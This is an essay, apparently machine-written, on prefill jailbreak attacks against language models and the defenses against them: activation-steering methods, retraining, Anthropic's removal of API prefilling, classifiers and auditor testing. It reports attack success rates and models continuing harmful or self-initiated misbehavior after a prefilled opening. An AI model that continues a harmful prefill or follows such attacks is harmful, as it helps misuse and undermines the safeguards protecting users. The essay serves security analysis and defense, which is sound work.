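On 50 requests from outside the training set, the difference made by the prefill fell from 52.0% to 0.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0% to 0.0% for Gemma-3-27B. (The paper elsewhere gives Gemma's starting figure as 52%.) Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 59.4% to 58.6%. A model that scores zero may still have answered some requests, because the measure excludes those it would answer without a prefill.

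Gautam and colleagues also tried to match the model's internal states over the prompt with and without the prefill. This failed because those states are already identical, which is also why Kwon's probe was immune. One such method left Gemma worse off, at 80%.

*J-Anchor* needs no retraining. It records the refusal and harm signals just before the prefill begins. If the refusal signal later falls below a target based on that record, *J-Anchor* raises it. It doesn't intervene on requests that don't register as risky at the start. The table shows the results on 313 harmful requests and the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model refused.

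| Model | Success, short prefill | Success, 500-token prefill | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |

Attacks on these models succeeded at most 3.8% of the time on two further sets of harmful requests. Against a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the long prefill succeeded 11.5% of the time. Math scores stayed close to those of the undefended models, but only when the defense left harmless requests alone. Otherwise, Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition problems fell from 87% to 43%.

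As a check, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity in random directions instead. On Llama, the short prefill still succeeded 49.5% of the time, which suggests that the refusal signal is what matters there. On Gemma, the prefill succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so random pushes blocked it almost as well as the real ones, and the explanation is in doubt for that model.

A company that wants to keep prefilling for honest customers would learn more from testing whether a defended model still continues a harmless prefill, such as the opening brace of a JSON reply. The MMLU score doesn't measure this, and the harmless requests in the *J-Anchor* table had no prefills.

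Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out *J-Anchor*, because it is extra code that runs alongside the model. Defences trained into the parameters are included in the download, but Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmful examples could still break the defence in their retrained Llama. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three recent models that other people had modified to remove refusals. These versions answered between 78% and 98% of the harmful requests without a prefill. A company that serves its model only through an API doesn't have this problem, because its customers can't change the parameters or the code around them.

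## Anthropic's response and the choices in API design

A company that serves its model only through an API can counter prefill attacks by training the model to stop partway through a harmful reply, or by rejecting requests in which the caller has written the start of the reply. In 2025, Anthropic worked on Claude Opus 4's resistance to these attacks. It then began rejecting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

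### Prefilling after the paper

Anthropic had given the EPFL group free access to its models for the evaluation. It kept prefilling, the feature that the attack used. In mid-2025, more than a year after the paper, Anthropic still called prefilling a "powerful technique" in its documentation and told developers that a little of it "goes a long way".

By then Anthropic had published its own evidence of the weakness, in a short section of the *System Card* (2025) released in May with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In several safety evaluations, prefill attacks were "sometimes effective at eliciting harmful behavior". In a dedicated test, Anthropic found that the weakness was "quite serious" in an early version, and targeted changes then reduced it to slightly above the level of earlier models. Anthropic gave no success rates for this test, so the result can't be compared with the 76% that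 the EPFL group measured on Claude 3 Opus.

In testing, early versions of Opus 4 followed harmful instructions in the system prompt far too readily, and Anthropic discovered that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included such prompts. After several repairs, the model very rarely behaved this way. The remaining failures generally needed both a harmful system prompt and a long prefill, usually repeated at every turn and often containing specialist knowledge that typical users would struggle to supply. An attacker who could write such a prefill would need less help from Claude, although an expert could also do more with the help it gave.

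Anthropic's main reassurance was that its most serious safety commitments did not depend on refusals. It had released Opus 4 with extra safeguards that work separately from the model and focus on biological risks. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests from an ordinary refusal test with these safeguards on, they blocked every harmful reply. However, the test used only plain requests, and the safeguards leave most other kinds of harmful request to the model.

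### The removal

Before Anthropic removed prefilling, it introduced structured outputs as a substitute for prefilling's most routine use, formatting. The caller supplies a schema (a description of the fields a reply must contain), and the API guarantees that the reply fits it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the public test version came out on November 14, 2025, and the finished version on January 29, 2026. Customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry still had only the test version at that point. A week later, on February 5, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, which does not accept prefills.

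The API returns a 400 (invalid request) error if a request to Opus 4.6 or a later model ends with an assistant message for Claude to continue.

Anthropic recorded the removal in one sentence of its release notes and gave no reason there. In its prompting guide, it explains that models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". This explains why most customers could manage without prefilling, but less clearly why Anthropic didn't keep the feature for those who still wanted it.

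One possible reason is that prefilling did not work when a model reasoned at length before answering, as newer Claude models can. Anthropic had already warned developers about this. On some later models, callers can't turn the reasoning off, as Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains for that model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 5.5 rejects a prefill even with reasoning turned off.

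Security is another plausible reason for the removal, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention it. The EPFL paper was 22 months old when Opus 4.6 came out, so the timing is weak evidence that the paper led to the removal. Anthropic has since withdrawn other controls, so prefilling may just have been one of several that the company no longer wanted to support. Opus 5.5 rejects requests that force the model to call a tool, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of the API dropped the settings for how randomly a model picks its tokens.

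On December 3, 2026, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted prefills on the platforms that Anthropic runs, and Haiku 4.5 did so only with reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also accepted them until three days earlier. Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. It had not announced a retirement date for Haiku 4.5 and promises at least 60 days' notice, so Haiku 4.5 should outlast Opus 4.5. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the services they run, so older models may last longer there.

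Developers who upgrade from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched on October 7, 2026, face the same change as everyone else. The *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* tells them to end their requests with a user message instead of a prefilled assistant message.

Anthropic's public API no longer offers any of the six models from the EPFL experiment. Anthropic retired the last of them, Claude 3 Haiku, in April 2026. Researchers can still apply for access to Claude 3 Opus, so they could probably repeat the part of the experiment that used it.

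### Substitutes and broken code

Anthropic's prompting guide suggests a replacement for each common use of prefilling.

| Former use | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Producing JSON or another fixed format | Structured outputs, or a plain request for the format |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt, with code to strip any introduction that slips through |
| Avoiding an unnecessary refusal | A clear request |
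| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks Claude to go on |
| Repeating context in a long conversation | A reminder in a user message, or a tool that supplies the context |

Most of these alternatives replace the prefill with a request. For instance, when a reply broke off, callers could once put the fragment at the start of the assistant turn. They now quote the fragment in a user message, so Claude can again refuse at the first token.

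With structured outputs, the API compiles the caller's schema into a grammar that the reply must follow, so a program that expects JSON gets JSON. Claude still fills in the content, but a schema can limit a field to a list of permitted values. Callers therefore keep some control over the words, and a provider would need to test this feature against attacks as well.

The advice about refusals depends on a claim that Claude now refuses fewer requests without good reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 provides some evidence for this, reporting that the model had the lowest rate of excessive refusals among the Claude models compared.

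The change still broke customers' code. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained of "No deprecation period, just gone" and pointed out that prefills scattered across a large program take time to replace. ProAndMax published a package that intercepts the prefill and converts it into a system-prompt instruction to begin the reply with the same text. This keeps old programs running, but the model may not follow the instruction.

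The lack of warning mainly hurt developers who wanted to use Opus 4.6 straight away. Programs that stayed on Sonnet 4.5 could use prefills for almost ten months after Opus 4.6 launched.

Some software may have sent prefills by accident. In *Bug*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity tool reported that sessions with Claude 4.6 models ran normally for several turns and then failed with the prefill error. One session used 130 credits and produced nothing useful. The user suspected that Antigravity had started ending conversations with an assistant message. An older model would probably have treated that message as a prefill and continued it.

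### What Anthropic can still test

Anthropic removed prefilling from the public API for Opus 4.6 but kept it for its own tests. It checks new models with an auditor, an AI agent that looks for bad behavior in another model. In tests of Claude 4, the auditor could write system prompts, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. It could also prefill the tested model's replies, and potentially its reasoning.

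One Claude 4 test shows how a prefill can expose unwanted behavior. A researcher greeted an early version of Opus 4 and prefilled its reply with a formatting tag from transcripts of an experiment with a fictional setting. The model went on to list instructions that nobody had given it, including one to avoid supporting concerns about animal welfare. Anthropic had published about 150,000 of these transcripts, and they had ended up in the model's pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fiction. Anthropic saw such invented instructions most often with that tag or with questions about animal welfare, and it removed most of them through further training.

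Outside researchers can no longer run that check on new Claude models through the public API. Anthropic considers the loss fairly small, writing of Opus 4.6 that unfinished-turn prefills provide "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself. The loss is much greater for anyone testing how well the model resists prefill attacks, because that test requires prefill.

Anthropic's published results have also changed. Ordinary callers can't prefill part of a reply from Opus 4.6, so when the auditor does, the scoring model is instructed not to count the resulting behavior towards many of the criteria. The published measure covers only complete assistant turns placed earlier in the conversation, which callers can still write. On this measure, Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes the unfinished-turn method as more powerful, so the reported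 improvement does not show how Opus 4.6 would respond to the attack the EPFL group used.

A few months later, Anthropic reported the opposite result in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. The two are versions of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic found Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue text in which it had supposedly started to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also saw this in its tests. Anthropic did not consider the behavior entirely new or "actively dangerous".

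Callers can't prefill an unfinished reply on either version, but rejecting prefills doesn't change how readily the model continues after a harmful opening. This matters if the opening comes from somewhere else. An AI agent working on a long task builds on its own earlier text, and it might make a bad start by mistake or because of malicious instructions on a web page. A model that readily continues prefilled misbehavior may be less likely to stop in those cases, though an opening written by a tester could differ from one the model would produce itself.

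Callers may also still be able to exploit part of the weakness. The API rule blocks only unfinished replies, and Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 finding doesn't distinguish these from complete earlier turns.

### Deciding what callers may write

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded more broadly that an API feature added for convenience can make an attack possible, as prefilling did for Claude and log-probabilities did for other models. They noted that random variation in a model's outputs hinders attacks by making it harder for a search to detect whether a small change to the prompt has helped. But this variation can also help an attacker who repeats a prompt until it works, so it is a poor defense on its own.

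If a provider allows prefilling, honest developers keep a simple and flexible tool, and outsiders can look for flaws without asking permission. But the provider must then rely on the model to stop after a harmful opening. Anthropic's experience suggests that this takes new work for each model. The weakness was serious in an early version of Opus 4, and Mythos 5 did worse than its recent predecessors even though Anthropic knew about the problem. The training methods that worked well on open-weight models might help, but the published tests used much smaller models.

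Rejecting prefills is more dependable because it requires no judgment about content. The API only checks whether the conversation ends with an assistant message, and this check works however weak the model is. The rule forces some customers to rewrite working code and also burdens outside researchers. It doesn't stop attacks that use only the prompt, such as the EPFL template. Attackers can also download open-weight models and prefill those instead, so the rule mainly protects abilities that Claude has and those models lack.

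A provider could also reserve prefilling for approved accounts. Anthropic already has much of what this would require. Its auditor can prefill Opus 4.6, it limits Mythos 5 to selected partners, and it lets researchers apply for access to some retired models. Its API can also apply different rules to different accounts. Since August 31, 2026, new accounts have faced a stricter check for changes to the earlier part of a conversation that includes the model's reasoning.

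Approved access would preserve most of the research value while keeping the feature from the general public. Someone would have to vet the applicants, and an attacker could steal an approved account's credentials. The company would also have a conflict of interest, because it would choose who may look for faults in its product. Anthropic's cooperation with the EPFL group and the UK institute suggests that this need not stop critical research, but a researcher without such connections may find it harder to get access.

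A provider can also screen requests and replies with a separate classifier, which blocks dangerous content no matter who wrote the reply's opening words. Screening can catch attacks that don't involve prefill, and a provider could use it without removing prefilling. Anthropic runs such classifiers on Opus 5.5. When one blocks a request, the API marks the response as a refusal and names the policy area, and the customer's program can try again with another model.

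However, classifiers make mistakes, and customers have to write code to handle the refusals. Anthropic does not offer automatic fallback to another model on Haiku 5.5. The classifiers Anthropic names for Opus 5.5 cover only cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, so a harmful reply on another subject could pass through. Within the areas they cover, classifiers can be hard to bypass. After internal and external attacks on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

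Anthropic now combines screening with a ban on prefills. The ban brings it closer to OpenAI, which did not commonly offer prefilling when the EPFL group did its research. Whichever features a provider offers callers, it can test its models through all of them before release. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that their work had informed Google's evaluation of Gemini 1.5.
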